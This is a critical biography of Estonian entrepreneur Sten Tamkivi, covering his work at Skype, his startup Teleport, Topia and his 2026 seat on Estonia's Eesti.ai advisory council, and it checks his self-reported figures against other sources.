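# Sten Tamkivi: A Professional Biography

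## From a Tallinn web agency to Skype, 1996 to the Microsoft sale

Sten Tamkivi (born 1978) is an Estonian technology entrepreneur and investor. He ran the Estonian office of Skype, the internet calling company, then co-founded the startup Teleport, advised the Estonian state and co-founded Plural, a European venture capital fund where he is a partner. His career has run alongside the growth of Estonia's technology industry, and in each job he took public positions on how governments should treat companies, most recently those that build AI. Much of the record comes from short biographies he wrote himself, and some of their figures are more reliable than others.

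Three investment terms recur in Tamkivi's story. A venture capital fund pools investors' money to buy shares in young companies that may grow very fast. A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. An exit is the sale or stock-market listing of a company, which lets founders and investors turn their shares into money. Tamkivi said in Деловые ведомости's *Стен Тамкиви о привлеченном миллиарде* (2026) that Tallinn now has enough venture capital for a growing company to raise tens of millions of euros without leaving the city. Estonia had almost no venture capital in 1996, when he started his first business, five years after the country regained independence.

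### Halo and Helmes

That business was a digital media agency, and he was 18. He writes in *Sten Tamkivi*, his profile on the website of the fund Plural, that he became the agency's chief executive "clearly without any clue what that job is". By his account, the agency led its market, was sold to the international advertising group DDB and eventually crashed in the dotcom years. Stanford University's catalogue entry for *Oral history interview with Sten Tamkivi, May 25, 2016*, by Tamkivi, Hjemdahl and Andersson, gives his year of birth as 1978, which is consistent with his being 18 in 1996.

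The agency, which the Plural profile doesn't name, was Halo Interactive DDB Estonia, according to a 2009 speaker biography, the Emerging Communications Conference's *Sten Tamkivi*. Startup Intros, a company database and not a strong source, dates DDB's purchase of the agency to 1997, barely a year after its founding. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists Tamkivi's time at Halo as ending in 2001, which is consistent with the company failing in the dotcom bust.

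Tamkivi calls Halo the first digital media agency in Estonia. Other sites repeat this, but nobody seems to have checked it. The 2009 biography more narrowly calls Halo the first "full service" agency, which could be true even if someone else had been building websites for money in Tallinn before him.

Halo mattered most because Tamkivi met the future founders and core engineers of Skype there while working on a web portal. Taavet Hinrikus, later Skype's first employee, was an engineer at the agency. Before joining them at Skype, Tamkivi was business development director at Helmes, a Tallinn software and consulting firm, from 2001 to 2005. His clients there were banks, telecoms companies and utilities. He had begun as a programmer and web designer but had studied public relations at the University of Tartu, and by 2005 his experience was mostly in running and selling projects.

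### What Skype was, and who owned it

Skype let people talk over the internet, for free if both had the program. A telephone company has to build and maintain a network to carry calls. Skype's software instead used its users' own computers and internet connections, an arrangement called peer-to-peer, so each new user cost the company very little. Skype made most of its money from people who bought credit to call ordinary phones. This business brought in $406 million in the first half of 2010, according to Skype's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2010), which the company filed to sell shares on the American stock market.

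The business idea for Skype came from a Swede, Niklas Zennström, and a Dane, Janus Friis. Three Estonian schoolmates, Ahti Heinla, Priit Kasesalu and Jaan Tallinn, wrote the software. They had already built Kazaa, a program for swapping music files, and they reused its peer-to-peer principle for voice. A fourth Estonian, Toivo Annus, managed the first office and the engineering of the core network. The engineering was largely Estonian, but Estonian World's *Skype and the Estonian start-up ecosystem* recounts that another Dane, Malthe Sigurdsson, created the interface, and that the marketing office was in London and the company's legal seat in Luxembourg. The program came out on 29 August 2003, and 10,000 people downloaded it on the first day.

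The online marketplace eBay bought Skype in September 2005 for $2.6 billion. Aster (2011) judges in *Microsoft to Acquire Skype, No Changes in Estonian Co's* that eBay never managed to fit Skype into its other operations. In November 2009, eBay sold most of the company for about $2 billion to a group led by the private equity firm Silver Lake, which included a Canadian pension fund and the Californian venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The deal also settled a dispute over Skype's underlying peer-to-peer technology. Joltid, a company controlled by Zennström and Friis, had held the rights to it throughout eBay's four years of ownership. Joltid handed over the rights and invested $80 million in Skype. The new owners filed for a stock-market listing in August 2010, but before Skype went public, Microsoft agreed in May 2011 to buy it for $8.5 billion. Microsoft shut the service down on 5 May 2025,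 as Michigan Public reported in *It's last call for Skype* (2025).

Tamkivi describes working under this run of owners as a "3 CEOs in 4 months" level of crazy.

### His jobs there, and the figures he gives for them

He joined Skype in 2005, by his own reckoning about 18 months after its launch. According to the 2009 biography, he was Head of Operations, in charge of sites, servers, internal IT and security. He managed engineering for Skype Devices, then became General Manager of e-commerce and later of desktop programs. By 2009 he was General Manager of Skype Estonia and Chief Evangelist, building relations with engineers, governments, universities and the press. Two years later Aster called him CEO of Skype Technologies, which was the name of the Estonian development unit, but he never headed Skype as a whole.

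Sources disagree on how long he managed Skype's Estonian office. The Lithuania Tribune's *Estonia’s IT talent quit Skype to set up their own companies* gives the dates as 2007 to 2012. The Baltic Times, reporting that he would step down on 31 March to study at Stanford, said he had managed the firm for seven years, which would date the job from his first day at the company. More likely, the newspaper counted all his years at Skype. He took a year's academic leave rather than resigning when he left for California, and the NFX list shows him at Skype until 2013.

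In his Plural profile, Tamkivi says he stayed at Skype for eight years "until the $8.5B exit to MSFT". The Microsoft deal came six years after he joined in 2005, so eight is right only if it includes his time as a Microsoft employee, some of which he spent at business school.

Tamkivi says Skype had 50 people when he arrived, and he is the only source for that figure. He also says he grew the Estonian office to 450. Outside counts are lower. Aster gives 336 employees in Tallinn at the end of 2009, *The many offspring of Skype* (The Baltic Times, January 2011) gives about 400, and The Lithuania Tribune gives 424 for 2013. Still, it is quite possible that the office peaked at about 450 around the time he left, and at worst he rounded up. It is harder to judge how much of the growth was his doing, because all of Skype was hiring. The company went from 640 employees and contractors to 839 in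 the year to June 2010.

Tamkivi writes that the Windows, Mac and Linux programs he ran had over 300 million monthly active users, which doesn't fit Skype's own filing. He held that job before the 2009 biography was written, and the filing reports that an average of 91 million people connected each month in the second quarter of 2009, and 124 million a year later. *New Skype Beta Makes Video VOIP a Snap* (Boulton, 2008), an article about the desktop program, reported a similar figure of 309 million users for the service. Those were almost certainly registered accounts, most of them idle. A year later Skype had 397 million accounts, and fewer than a quarter of them connected in a typical month.

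Monthly use eventually reached 300 million. ITnation's *Skype’s mission to become a ‘billion users’ company* (2013) gives that figure for April 2013, and Microsoft (2013) also reported 300 million users that September. By then Tamkivi had been out of the Estonian job for a year, and many people were using Skype on their phones. Even the peak is in some dispute. ERR News' *Skype's legacy much more than just free internet and video calls* puts it at 150 million a month, which is below the 170 million connected users that Aster reports for 2010. It looks as if Tamkivi attached a later total to an earlier job, when about 90 million people used Skype each month.

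### A window too large, a country too small

Early in 2008, 28% of Skype calls were video calls, and the desktop team rebuilt the Windows program around them. The test version of Skype 4.0, released that June, replaced the small chat window with one that filled the screen. Tamkivi says this taught him how angry "tens of millions" of users can get when a familiar program changes that much.

The anger is well documented, though on a smaller scale. The team received more than 45,000 comments, mostly about the interface, and BetaNews' *Skype 4.0 Beta 2 shrinks window, hints at Mac support?* (2008) called the reaction to the window's size universally negative. Within four months, Skype gave way and restored a compact view in a second test version, which Boulton (2008) described on the eve of its release in *Skype 4.0 for Windows Brings Back Compact Screen, Group Contacts*. The bet on video itself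 succeeded, and by the first half of 2010 video calls made up about 40% of the minutes Skype users spent talking to each other. The team's mistake was to give everybody a large window designed for video, including those who only wanted to type.

His other lesson from Skype, which he has repeated for years, is that "being small is an advantage," as he told Estonian World around the company's tenth birthday. He argued that a handful of people with a clever solution can beat a large workforce, as the first four engineers in Tallinn did. He also argued that a company from a tiny country has to think about exports from the first day, because its home market is too small to rely on. In 2020 he told Emerging Europe that an Estonian founder never presumes one language, one currency or one culture. He added that because everybody is selling abroad, founders at home have little reason to fight each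 other and tend to help each other instead.

Tamkivi makes a large exception for talent. By early 2011 Skype and two other firms, Playtech and Webmedia, had taken on most of the country's IT workers, and The Baltic Times described him going from seminar to seminar to lobby for solutions. The head of Microsoft Estonia said that year that Skype might need the state's permission to bring in engineers from abroad. Nine years later, in *What Makes Estonia’s Thriving Startup Ecosystem Tick?*, Tamkivi was still telling Scammell that there was "not enough local talent". Coming from a small country may well push a founder to think globally, but it doesn't help with hiring the next hundred engineers. Skype was also never confined to Estonia, since its founders were Scandinavian and its marketing was in London.

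The shortage shaped what he asked of governments. In *View from the C suite*, an fDi Intelligence interview from when he ran the Estonian office, he complained that agencies courting technology firms opened with tax structures and subsidies. He wanted to hear about schools, concerts, and whether the society would accept foreign workers. He said the most useful thing a state could do was improve education. Beyond that, it should create a level playing field and not interfere, because direct support came with too much bureaucracy for startups.

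### Did Skype seed Estonia's startups?

Estonians call the former Skype staff who went on to found or fund companies the "Skype Mafia", and many Estonians credit them with the country's whole startup sector. *The final call*, an article on estonia.ee, a website that promotes the country, gives the usual figure of "over 30" entrepreneurs. That figure seems to come from Tamkivi himself. In 2013, Estonian World published his count of 36 people with a Skype background who had started businesses. The figure therefore can't independently support what he says about Skype, and it doesn't show how many of the businesses did well.

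He made a bolder claim to the interviewer Arkadi Zaitsev, that "pretty much" every Estonian startup has founders, employees, investors or advisers who once worked at Skype. This may be true, but it proves little about Skype's influence. In early 2011 Skype employed about one in six people in Estonia's IT sector. If ten people were drawn at random from such a sector, the chance that at least one came from Skype would be about 84%. A startup with a few founders, some staff and a couple of advisers would therefore usually have a Skype connection, even if people had learned nothing from working there.

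When eBay bought Skype, over €100 million stayed in Estonia, most of it with the four original engineers, who invested through a firm called Ambient Sound Investments. The Baltic Times reported in 2011 that the firm had put €17.3 million into more than 30 companies in four years, and that about half of the country's most promising technology businesses had got their seed capital from it. Before that, according to the same report, only one person in Estonia could have been described as a venture capitalist. All Estonian startups together raised €6 million in 2006, according to Scammell, while the engineers' firm invested an average of over €4 million a year. If most of that went to Estonian companies, Skype money made up a large part of the country's startup funding for a few years.

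Some of the alumni companies are also large. Hinrikus co-founded the money-transfer firm Wise. Heinla and Friis started Starship Technologies, which makes delivery robots. Two former Skype managers took senior posts at the identity-checking company Veriff.

Conditions in Estonia, rather than the money, help explain why Skype's engineering happened in Tallinn. Jaan Tallinn, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Skype's journey from tiny Estonian start-up to $8.5 billion Microsoft buy*, credits the fresh start after Soviet rule, with its new laws and new leaders. A state programme to bring technology into schools dates from 1997 and the law on digital signatures from 2001, both before Skype. The law firm Sorainen points to cheap, computer-literate workers, and to Playtech, a gambling-software company whose development centre in Tartu trained people much as Skype did. Companies also pay no corporate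 income tax on profits they reinvest, a rule that Sequoia Capital, an American venture firm, lists among the country's attractions. These conditions helped Skype, and would have helped other companies even if Skype had not existed.

Public money may also deserve some credit for Estonia's startups. An anonymous blog, Dotteebubble, accused the government of overfunding them. When Zaitsev raised this, Tamkivi dismissed the writers as "trolls" and defended the spending. He said nine in ten experiments fail, so a society that wants the rare success has to help pay for the failures. He liked that Estonia invested through or alongside private funds instead of picking winners itself. He was more favorable to state support here than in his interview with fDi Intelligence, though in both he wanted officials kept out of choosing companies. Since some of the startups he was proud of had public funding,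 Skype's share of the credit is smaller.

Startup funding rose from €6 million in 2006 to just under €300 million in 2019, and Skype's early payouts can explain at most a small part of the later figure. Their effect was probably greatest in the first five years or so after the eBay sale, when hardly anyone else in Estonia was investing in startups. Skype also competed for staff with the young companies it is supposed to have helped start, since it paid almost four times the average Estonian salary. It became less attractive to staff after Microsoft took over. Estonia's share of Skype's development work fell from a third to about a fifth, according to Tamkivi's successor Tiit Paananen, and Tamkivi counted at least 50 key employees who left within a few years. Tamkivi left too and founded Teleport with other people from Skype.

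## Teleport and the idea that governments should compete for citizens

Tamkivi took a master's degree in management at Stanford's business school while on leave from Skype, and California's paperwork annoyed him. In *Former Head of Skype presents*, a talk he gave there in 2013, he described writing his first cheque at 35 because his son's school wouldn't take a card. He reckoned that if every Californian lost ten minutes a week to such chores, the state would waste 100,000 human years annually. His figures actually give about 38,000, and he seems to have counted each eight-hour working day as a full day. One reader objected that Estonia had built its banking from scratch, while America has to move far more money among far more banks. That is a fair point about cheques, but it doesn't justify making people contest parking tickets by post, another of his complaints.

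From 2013 to 2014 Tamkivi was an entrepreneur-in-residence at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had co-owned Skype before Microsoft bought it. In this role, a venture firm hosts someone while they work out which company to start. In February 2014 he and one of the firm's founders published an essay about Estonia's digital state. *Estonia* (Horowitz and Tamkivi, 2014) ended with a prediction that mobile citizens will flock to the states that create pleasant environments. Two months later Tamkivi started a company that depended on this prediction.

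### Three founders, or two

In September, FinSMEs (2014) reported that Teleport had raised a $2.5 million seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz, with SV Angel and Seedcamp also investing. According to Cobalt, the law firm that advised the Estonian founders, Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's original engineers, invested as well. Some money made from Skype therefore probably went into this startup too.

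Both reports name three founders: Tamkivi, Silver Keskküla and Balaji Srinivasan. Keskküla had joined Skype as a research engineer the same year Tamkivi joined. Srinivasan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Tamkivi later said that an essay Srinivasan wrote for *Wired* was a big reason they teamed up. But when MOVE Guides (2017) announced that it was buying Teleport, it named only the "early Skype employees" Tamkivi and Keskküla as founders. Three is almost certainly right, because Tamkivi still counted Srinivasan as a co-founder in Smithsonian magazine's *Where Should You Live?*, an interview that already gives figures for 2016. The announcement may have left Srinivasan out because only the other two were joining the buyer.

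If Srinivasan is counted as a founder, Andreessen Horowitz was backing a company started by one of its own partners and its entrepreneur-in-residence. The $2.5 million round it led is therefore weaker evidence of the idea's promise than the same round led by an outside investor would have been.

### How Teleport Cities worked

Teleport's first tool, released in November 2014, covered only the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimated how much rent and commuting time a startup worker could save by moving within the region. *Going global* (2014) describes the person it suited as someone who lived alone, rented, and could work remotely and move easily. Tamkivi called the tool a "technology preview".

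The main product, Teleport Cities, followed in 2015 and covered 100 cities. Tamkivi told The American Genius that the team had ranked 60 "startup-friendly" cities, then added smaller European capitals and some Asian hubs. Users then voted on which cities to add, and by early 2017 there were about 260.

Users picked the qualities that mattered to them, such as safety, clean air, schools or a tolerant society, then entered their line of work and monthly rent budget. The program listed cities, each with a match score for quality of life and an estimate of how much better or worse off the user would be there than in their current city. Users could change their answers and search again, or ask locals questions.

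In the launch discussion *Teleport*, Tamkivi said the first release drew on more than 100 layers of data from a few dozen sources. By 2017 he put the number at about 300. For some cities the company had salaries from current job offers and rents from the previous two weeks' listings, but for others it had to estimate from general economic statistics, so users could be comparing actual figures for one city with estimates for another.

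Teleport didn't publish its matching formula. How We Get To Next's *How Are Remote Workers Changing the World's Cities?* describes its reviewer's search for weather like Stockholm's, which returned Singapore as the top match, apparently because of its internet access, safety and environment. It seems a city could make up for a bad score on one quality with good scores on others.

In this example with invented numbers, a founder with $600,000 and a small team is choosing between City A, where she lives, and City B. The company costs include her salary, and the quality scores are out of ten.

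| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Company's costs per year | $510,000 | $210,000 |
| Months until the money runs out | 14 | 34 |
| Her monthly pay after tax | $5,250 | $3,250 |
| Her monthly rent and living costs | $4,500 | $1,800 |
| Left over each month | $750 | $1,450 |
| Clean air | 7 | 9 |
| Safety | 6 | 8 |
| Access to investors | 10 | 4 |

In City B, she earns over a third less but has nearly twice as much left over, and her company survives more than twice as long. If the match score were a plain average, City A would still score higher on quality, by 7.7 to 7.0. If she dropped access to investors from her list, City B would lead by 8.5 to 6.5. The financial comparison is mostly arithmetic, but the quality score depends heavily on which criteria she selects. Neither covers whether City B's government would let her in.

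MOVE Guides said Teleport had 250,000 users in 2016, who ran over a million searches. Tamkivi told Smithsonian magazine of "a quarter of a million accounts signed up", which is a weaker claim because many accounts may have been idle, as at Skype. Even if every account was active, a million searches is about four per account that year, which is reasonable for people considering a move but too few to suggest habitual use.

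### The case for competition

Teleport's tag line was "free people move". Its long-term aim, quoted in *Going global*, was to "make every single government compete for every single citizen in the world". Tamkivi said that places will attract certain people by creating a wonderful environment for them, and will lose residents by messing up what they offer.

People don't choose where they are born, but their birthplace largely determines which government they live under. Tamkivi discussed this in a 2015 podcast, *Software and Overcoming the Randomness of Birthplace*. Voting is a weak remedy for any one person because a single vote almost never changes the result, and the losers have to live with it. People can change which government they live under by moving. The legal scholar Ilya Somin calls this "foot voting" and connects it with political freedom in *Free to move* (2020).

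If enough people can leave, a government that wastes their time or gives them little for their taxes will lose residents and revenue. That gives it a reason to improve, which should also benefit the people who stay. Remote work makes the threat to leave more credible, because people who can keep their salaries give up much less by moving. As Cobalt explained when Teleport raised its money, jobs were becoming less tied to location, while the costs of housing, childcare and taxes still depended on where people lived.

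Governments have since begun to compete, at least for some people. Reason's *Digital Nomads Are Getting Caught in the War on Tourism* reports that dozens of countries have launched visas for remote workers since the summer of 2020. Jelesijevic (2025), in *How Europe can win the digital nomad race*, describes countries easing their rules for people who can choose among attractive tax regimes. Tamkivi deserves some credit for being early to this idea.

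But a nomad visa is an offer to newcomers. A government can use one to attract a few thousand well-paid programmers without changing its tax office or schools. Nomad visas therefore do little to support the strongest part of the argument, which was that people who stay would benefit from other people's freedom to leave. Tamkivi's phrase "certain people" describes this kind of competition better than "every single citizen" does.

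### Who can move, and who pays

Most people can't choose a country from a list. The reviewer for How We Get To Next, who had moved from London to Gothenburg, attributed the move to money, family support, a flexible career and "passport power", and pointed out that a young woman in a Nairobi slum has none of these. The Tony Blair Institute cites a survey of digital nomads in which 62% came from the United States or Britain, the median income was $80,000 and 90% had been to university.

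Tamkivi admitted to the same reviewer that many of Teleport's core users were white men from comfortable backgrounds who worked in software, and said he was trying to broaden the group. After the Paris attacks of late 2015, French press coverage brought in people whose jobs weren't on Teleport's list, and the company added 20 or 30 job categories. Retirees were also showing interest. Adding the categories made business sense, but a nurse whose job was listed would still need permission to work abroad.

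Visas are the harder problem, because software that ranks cities doesn't change who can enter them. Holloway's *An Era of Global Natives* argues that the coincidence of birthplace or heritage still determines where people can go, and for how long. In 2014 FinSMEs reported that Teleport was building a platform to tell people, among other things, "which visa to get". According to whereTOemigrate's *Teleport Alternatives 2026* (2026), Teleport never included visa data. whereTOemigrate has a motive to say this, since the page advertises a competing product whose selling point is visa data, but descriptions of Teleport Cities from its own time don't mention visa data either. Tamkivi could move around so easily partly because of his Estonian passport and digital ID, which he told Zaitsev were "a massive enabler" for this way of life.

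Competition for citizens can also hurt the people who stay. Someone who spends a few months in each of several countries uses their roads, police and hospitals but may not become a tax resident in any of them. High earners who move for lower taxes also reduce revenue in the country they leave. Suppose ten of a country's hundred taxpayers pay half the tax. If two of the ten leave, revenue falls by a tenth, and everyone else has to pay about 11% more to keep the same services. Competition might push the government to spend better, or to tax mobile people less and everyone else more. The reviewer added that well-paid arrivals can drive up local prices and force out longtime residents.

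Tamkivi doesn't seem to have answered the tax objection directly. He came closest when he described his own arrangements to Zaitsev. He chose his "physical and regulatory locations" according to need, spending about half the year in Silicon Valley and a quarter in Estonia. He kept companies in Estonia, partly for its "favourable taxes", and in Delaware to suit investors. This is ordinary for an international startup, and nothing suggests that he avoided tax he owed. His account explains why the system suits a founder, but doesn't address what happens to a country's budget when many high earners do the same.

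### From nomads to employers

A more practical difficulty for Teleport was that people rarely move. Tamkivi said in 2015 that the first web tool felt "very transactional" because someone who needed to move would run a search and be done. The company earned money by connecting movers with local contacts and services, so it could earn from each customer only around the time of a move. Tamkivi hoped a mobile app running in the background would keep people interested for longer.

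The team also built smaller tools. Wellfound's *Teleport careers* lists Runway, for comparing a startup's costs between cities; Sundial, for tracking a remote team's time zones; and Flock, for choosing where a scattered team should meet. The team had so many tools that a conference invited Tamkivi to speak about "immaturely large product portfolios". Several were for teams, though, and employers are better customers than nomads because large employers relocate staff every year.

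In his Plural profile, Tamkivi says that Teleport eventually switched to selling to businesses and that Topia then bought it. The switch may not have got very far by then. The sale announcement still called Teleport Cities the core product and named no employers among Teleport's customers.

MOVE Guides, which later became Topia, announced its purchase of Teleport on 3 April 2017. It made global mobility software, which helps employers manage staff who relocate or travel across borders. Tamkivi and Keskküla joined its leadership, and Teleport's Tallinn office became part of the company. Neither side disclosed the price. A reader commenting on Estonian World's *Estonian startup Teleport acquired by MOVE Guides* guessed that Teleport was losing money and had sold cheaply, which is plausible, but the reader gave no evidence. Since Teleport had raised only $2.5 million, even a modest price could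 have repaid its investors.

### Chief product officer at Topia

Tamkivi was chief product officer from 2017 to 2021, according to NFX. The biggest funding round while he was there raised $48 million. BounceWatch, a company database, dates it to 28 June 2017, while People Matters' *Global talent mobility platform Topia raises US$15 million in Series D funding* puts it in 2018. BounceWatch also lists another $25 million in January 2018, which may explain the discrepancy. If the June date is right, the round closed less than three months after he arrived, and the talks may well have begun before he joined.

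The company bought Polaris, another mobility business, in February 2018 and renamed itself Topia that April. Topia's *Building for the future* then announced job cuts and a plan to concentrate product development in Seattle and Tallinn. The Estonian office that came with Teleport became one of two development centres. Tamkivi acknowledges reductions in his own teams, writing that he scaled them "up and down by 100+ people".

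In March 2020 Topia, Tamkivi's employer, bought Monaeo, whose software tracks where a company's travelling employees are and warns when a trip could create a tax bill. FoundMe also describes a personal edition for people "managing residency risks across multiple jurisdictions". Teleport had set out to help people move wherever they liked, while Monaeo's software helped companies comply with tax rules wherever their staff went. Selling such software was probably the better business, and it partly addresses the worry about unpaid tax, at least for people on a payroll.

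Tamkivi says that in three years Topia launched "a coherent platform" on which Fortune 100 companies run their mobility programmes. By 2020 its products covered planning moves, managing them and paying staff abroad. BounceWatch lists Dell, apparently as a customer, and it is large enough to fit Tamkivi's description. Investors were putting in less money by then, and Topia (2020) announced a round of only $15 million that April, early in the pandemic, when few companies were sending anyone abroad. Tamkivi left the following year.

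Topia announced new funding and a new chief executive in 2023 (Topia, 2023). In June 2025 the investment firm Bow River Capital bought a majority stake in the company on undisclosed terms (MergerLinks, *Bow River Capital completed the acquisition of a majority stake in Topia*, 2025). That year Topia gave its headquarters as Denver (Topia, 2025). In 2026 it launched Horizon, a platform on which AI agents estimate the cost of a move, check compliance and draft company policies (Topia, 2026).

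MOVE Guides had promised to keep Teleport Cities open to the public, and for a while it went further. In *Where will people go?*, a presentation for Topia, Lepik (2018) used data on 350,000 knowledge workers and addressed cities as well as movers, with the question "How can we get people to move here?" That was about as close as Teleport came to urging governments to compete for citizens. The public site later shrank. According to whereTOemigrate, it was still partly online in 2026, but Topia was no longer developing it.

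## Advising the Estonian state, from President Ilves to the AI council

Tamkivi was already advising Estonia's president when he left for Stanford in 2012. AM's *Skype Eesti juhiks saab Tiit Paananen* (2012), a report of Skype's announcement, describes him as an adviser to Toomas Hendrik Ilves, president from 2006 to 2016. Tamkivi also headed the steering committee of the Estonian IT Academy, a programme to improve computing education, and sat on the board of the country's association of IT and telecoms companies.

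It is unclear when Tamkivi became an adviser to Ilves. Ilves visited Stanford in June 2009 and thanked the university for a seminar series on European entrepreneurship. eesti.ca (2009) names Tamkivi in connection with that series, so the two had probably met by then. The role most likely ended in 2012, because he gave up his other posts that year to study. His speaker biography for a 2022 e-government conference describes the role in the past tense. Neither that biography nor AM mentions pay. He was running Skype's Estonian office at the time, so the job was at most part-time and may well have been unpaid.

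The biography lists his subjects as entrepreneurship, startups and technology education. According to AM, he argued publicly for more skilled jobs, better teaching of science and computing, recruitment from abroad and a more tolerant society. Skype, his employer, was short of engineers, so these causes suited it too. His advice does not seem to have led to any particular law or policy.

Tamkivi also sat on the council of e-Residency, according to *Employment History of Sten Tamkivi*. That undated online profile is a weak source, although its entries for Ilves and the IT association match AM's report. The Estonian programme gives foreigners a digital identity they can use to run an Estonian company online. They can sign the company's contracts from abroad, but gain no right to live in Estonia. The programme began in 2014, the year Tamkivi started Teleport, and it suited his belief that governments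 should compete for people, because it let Estonia attract entrepreneurs without persuading them to move.

The same profile lists him as president of the Estonian Founders Society, an association of startup founders, again without dates.

His best-known writing on Estonia's digital state is still the 2014 essay with Horowitz. At the 2022 conference he named Web3 as the next technology that would change digital government. Web3 is a set of proposals for rebuilding internet services on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. In 2026 the government wanted his advice on AI.

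### Eesti.ai and its targets

On 27 January 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched Eesti.ai, the government's programme for adopting AI across the economy. Estonia's workforce is shrinking as its population ages, so Michal wants AI to make each worker more productive. He aims to "essentially double the value of Estonian people's work by 2035" (Government of Estonia, *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs*, 2026). The economy is supposed to grow by 25% in five years and 50% in ten, which would add €20 billion.

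These targets are hard to reconcile. In *Eesti.ai*, an analysis for a Polish research institute, Gołębiowska takes the aim to be doubling labour productivity. But if output per worker doubles while the economy grows by only 50%, the number of workers has to fall by a quarter, and ageing alone is unlikely to cause a drop that steep in ten years. Perhaps the doubling includes inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, 50% real growth would roughly double output in money terms, which is a much less ambitious target.

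The programme's own estimate in April was also more modest. O-mag's *Estonia’s ambition* reported that if Estonia became Europe's leader in using AI within ten years, the economy could grow by 1–2% a year, or €400–800 million. Growing by half in ten years takes about 4% a year, so at least half of the growth would have to come from something other than AI. Gołębiowska adds that studies still give cautious estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and that 23.4% of Estonian companies already used AI in 2025, against 8.4% in Poland. Estonia may already have made some of the easiest gains.

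### Who sits on the council

An advisory council leads the programme and reports to the prime minister. Invest Estonia's *Estonia launches bold AI initiative to double productivity* (2026) says it works like a government commission, with an annual report and quarterly meetings that the prime minister always attends. A team in the State Chancellery, the office that supports the government, coordinates the work under Kirke Maar, who used to run an Estonian centre for AI and robotics. The government makes the formal decisions, according to Eesti Elu's *Inside Eesti.AI, Estonia’s Plan to Bring AI Into Daily Life*. Council members probably still have more influence than most advisers, because they meet the prime minister every quarter.

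Tamkivi told the business newspaper Äripäev that the State Chancellery had approached various entrepreneurs to work out how Estonia could keep up with AI, and called it "a pretty sensible initiative". At the launch he said the council would spend the next few months settling the AI programme's contents and cost. He wanted it to choose the few projects that would matter most and to have something important to show within 18 months, which would be the end of July 2027.

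Markus Villig, founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, chairs the council. The government also named Tamkivi; Linnar Viik, who helped design Estonia's digital state; Taavi Madiberk of the energy-storage firm Skeleton; and Kaspar Korjus of Pactum, which sells AI software for negotiating with suppliers. ERR News' *Bolt founder Markus Villig to head up government's AI advisory council* listed the same five names just before the launch.

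Gołębiowska counts six original members. The sixth is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had invested in Teleport. Деловые ведомости also described him as a member later, in September. Gołębiowska doesn't list him among those who joined in April, so he may have joined quietly between the launch and that meeting. It is also possible that he was a member from the start and the government left him out of its announcement, which didn't claim to give a full list.

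### Three versions of 2030

Around the time of the launch, Tamkivi and a co-author published an Estonian-language article in Fomo.Observer describing three scenarios for the country in 2030. *Five men and an algorithm* (Burns, 2026) summarises them in English. Karen K Burns co-founded the Estonian AI company Fyma and lectures at Cambridge's business school.

In his first scenario, the "super-efficiency paradox", automation erodes the tax base. Gołębiowska explains that the IT sector's share of the economy grows while its workforce shrinks, and Estonia relies heavily on taxing labour. Suppose a company spends €1 million a year on staff, including €400,000 in tax. It then buys software for €100,000 that lets half the staff do all the work. The state collects €200,000 less, and the company is €400,000 better off. Estonia's tax exemption for reinvested profits, which helped the country's startups,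 would make the problem worse, because the state may get nothing from that gain for years if the company reinvests it.

In the "10X elite paradox", a small group of people who are extremely productive with AI pay for a large part of the state budget, and the country comes to depend on their decisions. They could ask for lower taxes and threaten to leave. This resembles the tax objection that Tamkivi left unanswered at Teleport. He seems to have taken the problem more seriously by 2026, at least as a possibility.

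In the hopeful scenario, "AI enlightenment", the gains spread across society. Tamkivi said Estonia was at a crossroads, with numbers about to move in directions that its "current state structure and social contract aren't prepared for". His view was more cautious than the official targets because he didn't assume AI adoption would be good for everybody.

### "Five men and an algorithm"

Burns used the scenarios to criticise the council Tamkivi had just joined. The scenarios raise questions about taxation, inequality and social stability, but the council had no lawyers, ethicists or social scientists. Its five members were all men: three entrepreneurs, a venture capitalist and an IT figure whose relevance, in Burns's view, "peaked years ago". None had deep experience of building or researching AI. Burns contrasted the council with an American advisory committee of 27 people from universities,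 companies and civil society, and asked how the Estonian members could have accepted their seats without wondering who else was on the list.

Estonia has spent decades digitizing its public records, and Burns argued that people who advise on their use need to understand privacy and fairness as well as efficiency.

Some of this is too harsh. Korjus runs a company that builds AI products, and entrepreneurs are a reasonable choice if the main job is to pick projects and get them finished, which a committee of 27 would find harder. But Burns is right about the larger questions. None of the five, including Tamkivi, has a career that made them a specialist in how to tax an economy with fewer employees.

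In response, Maar announced that the government would expand the council, and by Gołębiowska's account three people joined at the next meeting. Anima Anandkumar is a machine-learning researcher at Caltech who used to direct research at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Risto Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which Tallinn co-founded. Sirli Männiksaar chairs the board of Ericsson Estonia. The programme also gave extra capacity to deal with AI to the Chancellor of Justice's office, which checks that the state respects the law.

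The council gained a leading researcher, a policy specialist and two women, but apparently no economist or tax expert. Gołębiowska points out that taxes, income distribution and the social contract are outside the council's current scope. Adding an economist wouldn't help much unless the government also asked the council about these subjects. Tamkivi has described two serious risks to the Estonian state, and the council he sits on currently has the job of speeding up the technology that might cause them.

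### Fifteen projects

On 8 April the council approved 15 projects in six areas: skills, companies, the public sector, education, health and computing infrastructure. That was more than the "small number" Tamkivi had asked for in January, but Gołębiowska still sees it as a narrowing, because the government had funded dozens of pilots at once under its earlier AI plans.

Many of the projects are practical. Doctors and ambulance crews are to get software that writes up their notes, which is meant to halve the time they spend on documentation. Officials will try AI in drafting laws and buying goods. The Institute of the Estonian Language is to collect 10,000 human evaluations to improve how AI models handle Estonian, since it found in its own tests that cheaper models often do badly in the language. Another project will only work out how much computing power Estonia needs, before anyone decides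 whether the state should build its own.

Companies can apply for €20,000 vouchers to test AI and for development grants of €100,000 to €500,000. Tamkivi objected to such direct support in his Skype years. The programme's documents credit decisions to the council as a whole, so it is unknown whether he argued for the grants. Because he invests in technology companies, helping to design grants for them is also a potential conflict of interest. Burns doesn't raise this, and nothing suggests that Tamkivi has used his seat to benefit his own investments.

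Maar told Eesti Elu that most projects would run until the end of 2027, about five months beyond Tamkivi's original 18-month timeline, with the first interim results by December 2026. Деловые ведомости reported that Luukas Ilves, the former president's son, was due in October to take over the programme's work on AI in the public sector.

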